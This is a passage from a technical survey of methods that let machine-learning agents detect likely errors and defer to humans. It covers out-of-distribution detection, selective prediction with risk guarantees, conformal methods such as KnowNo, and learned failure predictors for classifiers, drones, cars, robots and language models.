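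They also found a numerical fault that can make the softmax score look worse than it is. Very confident networks produce probabilities so close to one that standard 32-bit precision rounds them to exactly one, so they can no longer be ranked. For the transformer trained on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit precision raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949. A new method can therefore seem better only because the researchers stored the softmax score with too few digits.

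Members of the same group later showed, in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), that AURC gives too much weight to a few very confident errors. At low coverage the classifier handles few inputs, so one error is a large share of them. When 10,000 inputs are ranked by confidence, an error at the top adds about 14 times as much to the AURC as one in the middle. Their replacement, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of accepted ones, which reduces that ratio to two. On CIFAR-10, the most confident errors tended to involve ambiguous or wrongly labelled photographs, so AURC partly measured faults in the data.

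Switching to AUGRC changed the top three in the ranking of scores on familiar test images in five of the six collections, so the exact order of methods in the earlier benchmark is unreliable. However, the softmax score also performed well in a study that used measures other than AURC.

### The same images for different models

That study, *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023), defines the inputs to reject as those the deployed classifier gets wrong, as Guérin and colleagues do. Earlier researchers had disagreed about covariate shift, with some trying to reject all shifted images and others trying to accept them all. Under this definition, rejecting them all is right only if the classifier fails on every shifted image, and accepting them all is right only if it fails on none.

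Real classifiers fall between the two. Averly and Chao compared a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with versions of CLIP, a model that learns from a large, varied collection of captioned images. On ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects in unfamiliar styles, the standard network was right 36.2% of the time, a CLIP model based on ResNet-50 60.6%, and a larger CLIP model 87.7%. On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because classifiers got them wrong, the figures were 0%, 22.8% and 70.7%. Deferring on every ImageNet-A image is right for the standard network, but about seven in ten of those deferrals would be unnecessary for the larger CLIP model.

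The maximum softmax probability was the best of five scores at finding errors on familiar images with every network tested. It was also generally the best at separating correct from incorrect answers on shifted images, but no score was consistently best on new classes.

Averly and Chao also report that the more accurate a classifier is on shifted images, the easier it is to tell its correct answers from its errors. Part of this trend comes from their metric, an F1 score for finding correct answers, which rises with accuracy even if the detector accepts every image. On ImageNet-R, such a detector would get an F1 of 0.53 for the standard network and 0.75 for the smaller CLIP model.

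Averly and Chao's result on thresholds is easier to apply. The usual threshold accepts 95% of all familiar inputs, including those the classifier gets wrong. Averly and Chao instead set the threshold to accept 95% of the familiar inputs that the classifier gets right. This is stricter because errors tend to have lower confidence scores. With a standard ResNet-50, all five detectors accepted fewer new-class images under the stricter threshold, and the softmax score improved the most, matching the more advanced methods. The extra familiar inputs that the stricter threshold rejects are mostly ones the classifier gets wrong.

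### Where novelty and failure coincide

New classes are the strongest argument for OOD detection, because each new-class input that a detector finds is a failure avoided. A benchmark made up of new classes leaves out errors on familiar inputs and under covariate shift, but it does test failure detection on new-class inputs. Jaeger and colleagues keep new-class tests in their benchmark for this reason. When they report results for new classes, they remove the familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, so that a detector's treatment of those images doesn't affect its score.

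The defence does not extend to unfamiliar inputs that the model can still get right. Li and colleagues, who criticise OOD detectors for measuring the wrong thing, recommend deciding first whether a system should detect a shift or cope with it. One of their own tests shows how easily the two goals get confused. The test used a language model trained on Multi-NLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar sentence pairs, the detectors accepted more than 95% of the pairs from another data set, SNLI, and Li and colleagues count these as detection errors. But SNLI uses the same three answers, so the model may have classified many of the pairs correctly. A trigger designed to catch failures should let those pairs through.

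### Two scores with two thresholds

If novelty scores are better at finding some new classes and softmax confidence is better at finding other errors, an agent could use both. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) test a trigger that lets the agent act only if the input's familiarity score and the classifier's confidence score each pass their own threshold. They count an error when the agent acts on an unfamiliar input or on a familiar one that the classifier gets wrong. All the unfamiliar inputs in these tests belong to new classes, so the trigger's handling of covariate shift remains untested.

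DS-F1 and DS-AURC extend two existing measures to pairs of thresholds (DS stands for double scoring). DS-F1 is the best F1 score that any pair can achieve. Precision here is the share of accepted inputs that the classifier gets right, and recall is the number of accepted inputs it gets right divided by the number of familiar inputs. DS-AURC is the average, across levels of coverage, of the lowest error rate that any pair can achieve. Coverage in this measure includes only familiar inputs.

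On ImageNet, adding the Mahalanobis distance to the softmax score lowered the average error rate from 9.8% to 7.7% when the new classes were very different from the familiar ones. When the new classes were similar, the rate fell only from 24.1% to 22.6%. F1 at the best single operating point barely changed, rising from 0.791 to 0.793 in the first case and staying at 0.706 in the second.

Even these gains are upper limits, because the measures choose thresholds using the correct answers for the test data. Two thresholds chosen this way cannot score worse than one, since one of them can always be loose enough to accept everything. Li, Sha and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on a CIFAR-100 classifier, choosing thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data and then applying them to handwritten digits. The softmax score alone had an F1 of 0.244, a novelty score alone 0.249, and the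 two together 0.260. With the best thresholds for digits, the two together would have reached 0.319, so adding a second score helped much less than knowing which unfamiliar inputs to expect would have.

Training a better classifier also helped more than adding a second score. The SURE+ training method, which uses blended and distorted images and averages the network's weights over time, raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 81.7%. With the softmax score alone, F1 rose from 0.674 to 0.707 on similar new classes and from 0.570 to 0.614 on very different ones. Adding the best second score to the original network raised F1 to only 0.677 and 0.592.

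### What later work changed

Several later studies judge monitors by the errors they catch. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses Guérin and colleagues' definition in its work on choosing thresholds, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies it to camera-based aircraft landing systems. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) uses the broader task set out by Jaeger and colleagues, and also finds that OOD methods are poorly suited to it.

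Another study of camera-based landing, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), defines a model's scope differently. An image is within scope if it activates the internal features the network relies on for its prediction. If it doesn't, the system should discard the prediction, even if the image looks normal and the network is confident. A monitor can check this without knowing the right answer, but the network may still be wrong when the features are present.

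For familiar images, recent evidence still favours confidence scores. *ShiftGuard* (2026) measured how many images a classifier could handle while a statistical guarantee kept its error rate below 5% or 10%. Scores based on confidence matched or beat scores that included feature distance, both on this test and on every ranking measure. With only 250 labelled images to set the threshold, a combination of confidence, entropy and distance could not guarantee the 5% limit.

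The case for using the plain softmax score under shift has weakened. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that the score barely responds to changes in a network's features that leave the network's confidence the same. Their method, CANARY, also measures how typical the features are for the predicted class in the aspects that confidence doesn't reflect, and it can be tuned on familiar data alone. Across five networks, it matched or improved on the softmax score in 382 of 385 tests under shift when measured by a variant of AURC, and in 379 when measured by AUROC. It gained most on natural shifts such as ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. CANARY helps most where the softmax score is weakest, so an engineer can estimate the benefit before any shift occurs from how well the softmax score performs on familiar data.

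## Selective prediction: abstaining when confidence is low

CANARY and the maximum softmax probability rank inputs by confidence, but an engineer still has to choose how low confidence can fall before the agent stops acting. Selective prediction is the study of this choice. A selective predictor consists of a model f, which gives an answer f(x) for every input x, and a selection function g, where g(x) equals 1 if the agent acts on that answer and 0 if it abstains. Usually g(x) is 1 when a confidence score reaches a threshold. Abstaining here means deferring to a human.

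Suppose the agent receives N inputs, accepts n of them (the sum of g over all inputs) and gets k of the accepted ones wrong. Then

coverage = n/N

selective risk = k/n

Selective risk is the error rate on accepted inputs. The table sorts ten invented predictions by confidence. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk if the agent accepts that prediction and all those above it.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
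|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.98 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.96 | wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 0.93 | right | 40% | 25% |
| 0.90 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.84 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.75 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.66 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.58 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.51 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk–coverage curve. It starts at zero, jumps to 33% when the confident error is included, falls to 14% as more right answers are added, and then climbs unevenly to 30%, the model's error rate when it never abstains. A perfect ranking would put all seven right answers first, so its curve would stay at zero up to 70% coverage and then rise through 12.5% and 22% to the same 30%. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) call the distance between the two curves the selective classification gap in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective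 Classifier?* The AURC, which averages the risk over all coverage levels, is about 19% for the table and 6% for the perfect ranking.

### Order and probability

The curve depends only on the order of the confidences. Squaring every number in the first column turns 0.99 into 0.98 and 0.51 into 0.26, but the order and the curve stay the same. An engineer who wants 50% coverage moves the threshold from 0.90 to 0.81 and accepts the same five predictions.

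Unlike a risk–coverage curve, the cost rule compares the confidence with a fixed number, such as 90% when an error is ten times as bad as a deferral. At that threshold, the agent would accept five predictions using the original confidences but only three using the squared ones, and at most one of these sets can match the actual success rates. The cost rule therefore needs calibrated confidences, while a risk–coverage curve needs only a good ranking.

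Recalibrating a model therefore often does little to improve how it ranks inputs. Rabanser and Papernot point out that if a correction preserves the order of the scores, the model accepts the same inputs at a given coverage. They tested temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant before the softmax and can reorder inputs slightly. On CIFAR-100, it clearly improved calibration but barely changed the gap. An ensemble of five networks reduced the gap most, because averaging their predictions reorders the inputs.

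### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

An engineer without calibrated probabilities can choose a threshold by checking the agent's answers on labelled examples kept out of training. If the agent accepts 500 of them and gets five wrong, its error rate on accepted examples is 1%, but its true rate could be higher. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, account for this with a bound b. For n accepted examples with k errors, b solves

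the sum over j from 0 to k of C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n. The left side is the probability of k or fewer errors if the true error rate is b. Setting it equal to a small δ, such as 0.001, makes b the highest error rate that is still plausible given so few errors.

The Selection with Guaranteed Risk algorithm sorts the examples by confidence and runs a binary search for a confidence threshold. If the bound on the error rate at one threshold is below the target, it tries a looser threshold next; otherwise, it tries a stricter one. Each threshold tried adds another chance that a lucky sample makes the error rate look lower than it is, so the algorithm divides δ by the number of steps, which is 13 for 5,000 examples.

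The bound requires a lot of data. With no errors among the n accepted examples, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, so certifying a 1% error rate at δ = 0.001 takes 688 accepted examples. Dividing δ by 13 raises this to 943.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on a CIFAR-10 network with an error rate of about 6.5%. They used half of the 10,000 held-out photographs to set the threshold and the other half to check it. With a target error rate of 1%, the network accepted 78.6% of the second half and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it accepted 96.0% and got 4.86% wrong. On ImageNet, they guaranteed an error rate of 2% at almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's top five.

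The bound is valid for any confidence score, but a poor ranking reduces coverage and may leave no threshold that meets the target. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) shows that the effect can be large on the ARC-Challenge question set. At a 10% error rate, the language model Qwen-7B could answer only 0.9% of questions when the score was the average log-likelihood of its answer, but 46.3% when the score came from the model checking its own answer. The advantage was much smaller on TruthfulQA, where the model's check lowered the error rate at 80% coverage from 44.4% to 39.5%. The summed log-likelihood did better, at 37.5%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses the same kind of bound to decide when a language model should answer a question.

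### A robot that asks which bowl

A robot can also ask for help when more than one plan remains plausible. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces such a trigger, called KnowNo. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model writes four candidate plans, and the program adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then assigns a probability to each option.

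To decide how probable an option must be to count as plausible, Ren and colleagues collected 400 scenarios and labelled the right option in each. A scenario's score is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right option. For a target success rate of 85%, the basic method sets q to the 341st smallest score, because 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341. In a new scenario, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

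If q is 0.8, for example, an option needs a probability of at least 20% to be in the set. If the plastic bowl gets 55% and the metal one 35%, the set contains both, so the robot asks the person to choose. If the plastic bowl gets 90%, the set contains only that plan, and the robot carries it out.

If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. Its score is therefore at most q, and the right option is in the set, with probability at least 341/401, or just over 85%. This guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that Ren and colleagues might have collected. They adjust the cut-off so that, with 99% probability, the target holds for the calibration set they did collect. For tasks with several steps, they base the score of a whole sequence on the lowest probability that the model gave to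 any right step.

The guarantee of task success also holds only if the human answers correctly, the text given to the model describes the scene accurately and the robot can carry out the chosen plan. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot arrived at a right plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. It completed only 76% of the tasks because it could not always carry out the plan. Without help, it chose a right plan in 62% of trials. In a test without the physical robot, Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options labelled D and E. Planning success stayed at 87%, but the rate of asking for help rose to 86%.

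This guarantee covers all scenarios, including those in which the human chose the plan, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv's covers only the inputs that the agent handles alone. For example, a robot that asks for help in 67 out of 100 scenarios and fails in 15 meets an 85% target even if all 15 failures are among the 33 scenarios it handled alone. Its error rate when acting alone would then be 45%.

### When new inputs differ from the calibration data

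Both guarantees depend on new inputs coming from the same distribution as the calibration examples. They can fail when the mix of inputs changes, even if every input is of a familiar kind. Suppose that, at the chosen threshold, an agent gets 0.5% of accepted easy inputs wrong and 5.5% of accepted hard ones. If 90% of accepted inputs are easy, the error rate is 1%. If only half of them are easy, it rises to 3%, although the agent is as reliable as before on each kind.

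In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested selective prediction with models answering multiple-choice questions. When the mix of question groups shifted, a single threshold exceeded the error limit for individual groups in up to 47% of trials. They set separate thresholds for nested groups, such as a topic and the difficult questions within it. On ARC-Challenge, two of the three models then never exceeded the limit in 500 trials, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that a conformal guarantee also failed when only the class frequencies changed.

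The same shift can harm some models much more than others. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, trained classifiers for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on data from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic and tested them on later data. The classifiers' prediction sets should have contained the right answer 90% of the time. On the later data, that rate fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another.

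Standard shift detectors flagged all eight tasks, and the size of the measured shift barely correlated with the size of the drop (at most 0.19). Novelty therefore did not predict which guarantees would fail. A classifier's reliance on its single most important feature was a better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.83 with the drop. This measure worked much less well for random forests and neural networks than for the boosted decision trees in the main experiment.

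An engineer who knows how the inputs have changed can correct for the change. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) handles covariate shift by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. Without that knowledge, an engineer can still monitor the agent's coverage, which requires no labels. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) bounds how much coverage should vary on familiar data and treats a violation as a sign of shift. This works only if the shift changes the agent's confidence. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee for arbitrary shifts must either rest on assumptions about the shift or allow the agent to abstain on some inputs.

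### Better rankings under shift

Distribution shift can damage the ranking of inputs as well as the threshold. As Rabanser and Papernot corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs more heavily, the classifier's results fell further below those of a perfect ranking, and a new threshold alone would not have closed that gap. Two recent papers look for scores that rank inputs better.

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) starts from a weakness of the softmax score. Multiplying all of a classifier's raw scores by the same positive number never changes its answers, but it can change which answers get the highest confidence scores. For example, an input with raw scores of 6, 5, 0 and 0 has a top softmax probability of 0.73, while one with raw scores of 6, 4.5, 4.5 and 4.5 has a top probability of 0.60. Multiplying all the raw scores by four raises these probabilities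 to 0.98 and 0.99, which reverses their order.

Liang and colleagues instead use the margin, the highest raw score minus the second highest. The margins here are 1 and 1.5, so the second input ranks higher at any scale. A variant first divides each raw score by the length of that class's weight vector, which turns it into a distance from a boundary.

They tested these scores on a mix of familiar images, images with covariate shift and images from new classes. The table gives the AURC, as a percentage, for EVA, a large ImageNet classifier. The nearest-neighbour score comes from novelty detection and measures how far an input lies from familiar examples.

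| Score | Familiar images | With corrupted images | With new classes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2.4 | 4.8 | 11.7 | 5.4 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 3.4 | 5.9 | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 4.6 | 6.8 | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| Energy | 6.9 | 11.1 | 18.1 | 11.8 |

The margin's advantage was largest among the most confident predictions. On the combined set, the average error rate at coverage levels up to 10% was 0.3% for the margin and 5.2% for softmax. But new classes make up less than 2% of that set, so the last column provides little evidence about how well the scores handle them. The nearest-neighbour distance did best where new classes were more common. On wildlife photographs and product reviews, the margin and the softmax score did about equally well, so the margin can safely replace softmax in more cases than it greatly improves on it.

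Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive the ideal score from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the classifier is right and that it is wrong. Let p_c(x) be the density of x among inputs that the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) its density among those it gets wrong. The lemma shows that the best score is

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

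or anything that ranks inputs in the same order. Among all rules that reject the same share of right answers, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones. Bayes' rule connects it to the competence estimate in the cost rule. If a is the classifier's overall accuracy, the odds that it is right about x are s(x) × a/(1 − a). Ranking by the ratio is therefore the same as ranking by the probability of success. As with Chow's rule, unfamiliarity alone does not lower the score.

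The two densities are unknown, so Heng and Soh approximate them using training examples. Their version of the Mahalanobis distance, Δ-MDS, fits one set of class centres to the examples the classifier gets right and another to those it gets wrong. An input scores higher if it is closer to the first set and further from the second. Δ-KNN instead compares distances to the nearest examples in each group. Δ-MDS is optimal if the features in each group follow normal distributions, and Δ-KNN becomes optimal as the number of examples grows without limit.

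They tested the scores on a CLIP model using ImageNet and six test sets that mixed it with shifted images, such as sketches, corrupted photographs and objects in unusual positions. The average AURC fell from 11.3% with the plain Mahalanobis distance to 6.5% with Δ-MDS, and from 9.8% with plain nearest neighbours to 5.9% with Δ-KNN. Recording where the classifier goes wrong therefore made both novelty scores much better at predicting errors, and better than the softmax score, which had 8.4%. But the simple margin, at 5.7%, was slightly better than either new score, and adding Δ-KNN to the margin gave the best result, 5.0%.

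The gains were much smaller on text. For a classifier of Amazon reviews under covariate shift, the best combination had an AURC of 13.6%, compared with 13.9% for softmax alone. Δ-MDS still did much better than the plain Mahalanobis distance (14.4% against 22.2%), but this improvement only brought it close to softmax.

### Errors that pass the threshold

In a simulation with four overlapping classes of points in a plane, Liang and colleagues' margin score first rejected the points closest to the boundaries between classes. A confidence trigger of this kind catches a familiar frog that the network nearly classified as something else. It lets the agent act on the plain cat. It also lets the agent act on the bright cat, which a novelty trigger would needlessly defer, if the brightness has not lowered the network's confidence. It catches the frog among cats and dogs only if the scores for cat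 and dog happen to be close.

Larger shifts can move inputs deep into another class's region. When Liang and colleagues moved each point by up to 0.5 in each direction, most errors stayed near a boundary and the margin remained the best score. With shifts of up to 2, many points landed among those of another class, and the margin lost its advantage at high coverage.

Confident errors on familiar inputs pass the threshold too. In the table of ten predictions, the agent can avoid the error it makes with 0.96 confidence only by deferring on eight inputs, including five it would have got right.

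Language models make many such errors. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put about 22,000 factual questions to five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each pair was a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions. The base version of Qwen3-8B gave 1,935 answers with at least 95% confidence, and 2.6% of them were wrong. The instruction-tuned version gave 6,908 such answers, and 25.6% were wrong. Confident errors were most common on moderately obscure subjects.

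Setting a new threshold on labelled data would correct some of this overconfidence, but further training also made semantic entropy worse at ranking answers. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. Its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for instruction-tuned ones. In 68% of the tuned models' confident errors, repeated sampling produced the same false answer.

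Newer models have a similar problem when they lack information that the question depends on. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 456 questions that relied on definitions the model wasn't given. The model's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.62, and measuring disagreement among ten sampled answers worked no better.

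## Predictors trained on an agent's past failures

A confidence threshold lets through any error the agent makes with high confidence. If these errors follow a pattern, a second model may be able to learn it from records of the agent's successes and failures. To build such a failure predictor, an engineer runs the agent on many inputs, labels each outcome, and trains the second model to estimate the probability of success. The predictor can use the raw input, the agent's internal features or the task history so far. The engineer then sets a threshold on the estimate. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) points out that this threshold works exactly as in selective prediction.

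The training label determines how a handoff can help. A predictor of wrong answers lets a human replace a single answer. A predictor of task failure lets a human take over partway through, but each label requires a complete run and does not show when the trouble began. A predictor of irreversible states shows when the agent can no longer continue without help.

### Wrong answers

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) describes ConfidNet, a failure predictor for image classifiers. It is trained to predict the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class, rather than a label of right or wrong. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a dog a 60% chance of being a cat and a 40% chance of being a dog. The maximum softmax probability is 60%, the same as for a picture of a cat with identical outputs. The true-class probability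 is 40% for the dog picture and 60% for the cat picture, so it separates the error from the right answer.

A true-class probability above 1/2 guarantees a right answer, because no other class can have a higher probability. With K classes, a true-class probability below 1/K guarantees a wrong answer, because some other class must have a higher one. For values in between, the answer can be right or wrong.

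Computing the true-class probability requires the correct label, which a deployed agent doesn't have, so ConfidNet estimates the probability from the classifier's features. Corbière and colleagues freeze the classifier, attach a small network to its second-to-last layer, and train that network to minimise the squared difference between its output and the true-class probability. They then fine-tune a separate copy of the feature layers, which improves the estimate without changing the classifier's answers.

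Corbière and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, with errors as the positive cases. ConfidNet scored 0.499 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.454 for the maximum softmax probability, and 0.737 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.720. The largest gain, from 0.377 to 0.574, was for a small network that reads handwritten digits. Training ConfidNet on right-or-wrong labels instead of a graded target gave 0.480 on CIFAR-10. They think the graded target helps because it carries more information about each image, which matters when errors are few.

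### A few seconds' warning

In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) built a predictor for a drone that flies through a forest using a single forward-facing camera. The drone estimates distances from the video and checks 78 possible paths for collisions. To label the drone's mistakes automatically, they added a stereo camera, which measures distance more reliably, and treated its results as correct. Each image's label was the share of paths that the single-camera system had correctly classified as safe or unsafe.

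The predictor uses only the raw video, so it can reject an image before the drone's vision system has processed it. When its failure score exceeded 0.5, the drone moved without turning for about three seconds to get a better view, instead of calling a human. With this trigger, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average before a pilot had to intervene. The predictor was also better at identifying bad distance estimates than the vision system's own uncertainty, which did little better than chance with the least reliable of three vision systems.

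A car that returns control to its driver must give them time to react. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained one network to choose a steering angle and speed from camera images, and another to predict whether the first would fail within the next two seconds. They counted a failure whenever the first network's choice differed too much from the human driver's. The strictest limits were 5° of steering or 2 km/h, and the loosest were 10° or 5 km/h.

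Hecker and colleagues compared the predictor with handing control to the human at regular intervals for the same share of the time. With the human driving 25% of the time, they report a safety gain of 19% under the strictest limits and 154% under the loosest. They do not define this gain, but it probably compares the failures that remain, because their largest figures are too high to be increases in the number of failures prevented. Regular handovers should leave about 75% of failures, so on this reading the predictor left about 63% under the strictest limits and 30% under the loosest. The predictor also did better than a trigger based on the driving network's uncertainty.

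Disagreement with a human driver is an imperfect label for danger. The driving network was not given a planned route, so it could not predict which way the driver intended to go at a junction. Junctions were among the places where it failed most. A predictor trained on these labels will learn to hand over at junctions even when the network's choice would have been safe.

### Tasks that fail partway through

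A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the lid on the pot". *SAFE* (2025) introduces a failure predictor that reads features from the model's last layer. In one version, a small network gives each moment of a run a value between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running total of these values. Training raises the total in failed runs and lowers it in successful ones.

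This method needs only one label per run, but it treats every moment of a failed run as evidence of failure, including the good moves before anything went wrong. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that copying a run's label to every moment makes the training data noisy, while labelling each moment separately costs too much. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* that training on the part of a run before the failure increased early detection by up to 30% at the same false-alarm rate.

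Run length can also make a predictor look better than it is. In LIBERO, one of the simulators that *SAFE* uses, a run stops when the robot succeeds or when time runs out, so failed runs always last longest. A predictor that only counted seconds would appear perfect. For each LIBERO task, *SAFE* therefore measures the predictor's performance at the time when the shortest run ends.

Conformal prediction on successful runs sets the threshold so that at most a chosen share of new successful runs should ever cross it. The threshold changes over the course of a run because the scores of successful runs also change. In one simulated test, the predictor flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step. If a robot's score crosses the threshold, the robot can stop or a human can take over.

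### States that cannot be undone

A robot arm that pushes an object off the table can't finish its task until someone puts the object back. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) train a classifier to recognise such states while the robot is still learning the task. The robot asks for help when the estimated probability that its state is reversible falls below 0.5. Other methods, such as ThriftyDAgger, instead use the estimated risk of failing the task.

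Labelling states as reversible or irreversible takes few human labels, because every state in a run after an irreversible one is also irreversible. A human can therefore label the middle state of a run, infer the labels for one half, and repeat on the other half. A run of 1,000 states takes about ten labels. In a simulated maze, Xie and colleagues needed 3,260 labels for 200,000 states.

The same labels teach the robot to avoid getting stuck, because the training method gives any action that leads to an irreversible state a lower value than every other action. On simulated object-handling tasks, robots needed about 100 interventions in three million steps, up to 15 times fewer than with earlier methods. The robot still asks for help only after it seems to be stuck. That is acceptable when a human can reset the scene, but too late if the irreversible event is a broken machine or an injury.

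### Handing over in the middle of an answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it too can hand over partway through. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) describes a small model that repeatedly updates its estimate of how likely its finished answer is to be right. If the estimate falls too low, the small model passes the task to a stronger model, which acts as the expert.

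Each token provides evidence about whether the answer is right, such as how uncertain the small model was when choosing it. Labelled past answers show how common each level of uncertainty is in right and wrong answers, and the method multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of the first frequency to the second. For example, suppose the odds start at 1.5, a probability of 60%. If a token's level of uncertainty is twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones, the odds halve to 0.75, or 43%.

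The threshold extends the cost rule. As before, let E be the cost of an error and L the cost of deferring. Let q be the probability that the expert is right, c the cost of writing one more token and r the number of tokens left. If the only choices are to escalate now or finish alone, the small model should escalate when its estimate is below

q − L/E + r × c/E

With a perfect expert and no tokens left, the threshold for escalating is 1 − L/E, where L is the penalty for escalating and E is the penalty for an error. In Shaikh's simulation, the expert is right 90% of the time, and the penalties are 1 for an error, 0.15 for escalating, and 0.002 for each of 40 tokens. The threshold starts at 0.83 and falls to 0.75 as the tokens run out. Since the small model starts with a 60% chance of being right, this rule escalates 62% of tasks at the first token.

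A better rule accounts for the value of waiting for more evidence. Shaikh works backwards from the last token, comparing escalation at each point with letting the model write one more token and deciding again. The threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08 for most of the answer and rises to 0.75 at the last token. In the simulation, this rule raised accuracy from 93.4% to 96.0% and reduced escalations from 68% of tasks to 40%.

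Shaikh's test on real models used a simpler, constant threshold. The small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 62.3% of 257 programming tasks, while the expert, with 7 billion, solved 80.9%. A logistic regression estimated the chance of success from running averages of three measures of token uncertainty. Its AUROC rose from 0.51 near the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end. With a threshold of 0.5, the small model escalated 37% of tasks to the expert, on average 29% of the way through its answer, and overall accuracy reached 74.7%.

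Escalating only after a complete answer gave similar accuracy but used 1.41 times as many tokens as the small model alone, compared with 0.98 times for escalating midway. These figures count tokens from both models equally, but the larger model needs more computation per token, so they understate the computation used by escalation in both cases. The larger model also failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the small model got wrong, so even a perfect predictor could not have raised accuracy above 83.3%.

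### When the predictor is out of its depth

A failure predictor has fewer failures to learn from as the agent improves. Collecting 1,000 failures takes about 10,000 runs if the agent fails once in ten runs, and about a million if it fails once in a thousand. Failures recorded before the agent improved may not help, because the improved agent fails on different inputs.

ConfidNet had few errors to learn from, because a classifier makes few on images it has already been fitted to. When Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on a held-out tenth of the data instead, its score on handwritten digits dropped from 0.573 to 0.334. The digit classifiers were more than 97% accurate on the held-out images too, so they made few errors there as well. On CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 96% on training images but only 66% on held-out ones, ConfidNet scored slightly higher when trained on the held-out data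 (0.739 against 0.737).

The predictor can also be confidently wrong on inputs unlike those it was trained on. If a classifier trained only on cats and dogs receives a picture of a frog, it has no output for the correct class, whose probability ConfidNet is meant to estimate. ConfidNet's training images included no such cases. ConfidNet also starts from the classifier's own features, so if these make the frog look like a cat, the classifier may answer "cat" and ConfidNet may report high confidence in that answer.

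A predictor that uses the raw input does not depend on the agent's features, but it still has to generalise from its own training data. During test flights, Daftry and colleagues' predictor flagged open ground, which was absent from that data, as well as overexposed images and sharp turns. This is encouraging, but they could not check its warnings because they had no correct distances from those flights.

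The irreversibility classifier can err in either direction. In the maze, it labeled everything except the route to the goal irreversible, including areas the agent could have left, but this did no harm because the agent didn't need to go there. Xie and colleagues warn that if irreversible states first appear late in training, the classifier may label them reversible, and the agent may then get stuck without asking for help. Training a third model to catch such errors would require records of them, which are even scarcer than records of the agent's failures.

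Shaikh proves that if the only choices are to escalate now or finish alone, and the threshold is the one given by the formula, errors in the estimate raise the average cost by at most E times their average size. To show the effect of confident errors, Shaikh made some wrong answers in the simulation produce the same evidence as right ones. When 30% of wrong answers did so, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and escalations fell from 47% to 37% of tasks. Someone who watched only the number of requests for help would have thought the small model was improving.

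### Evidence from unseen tasks

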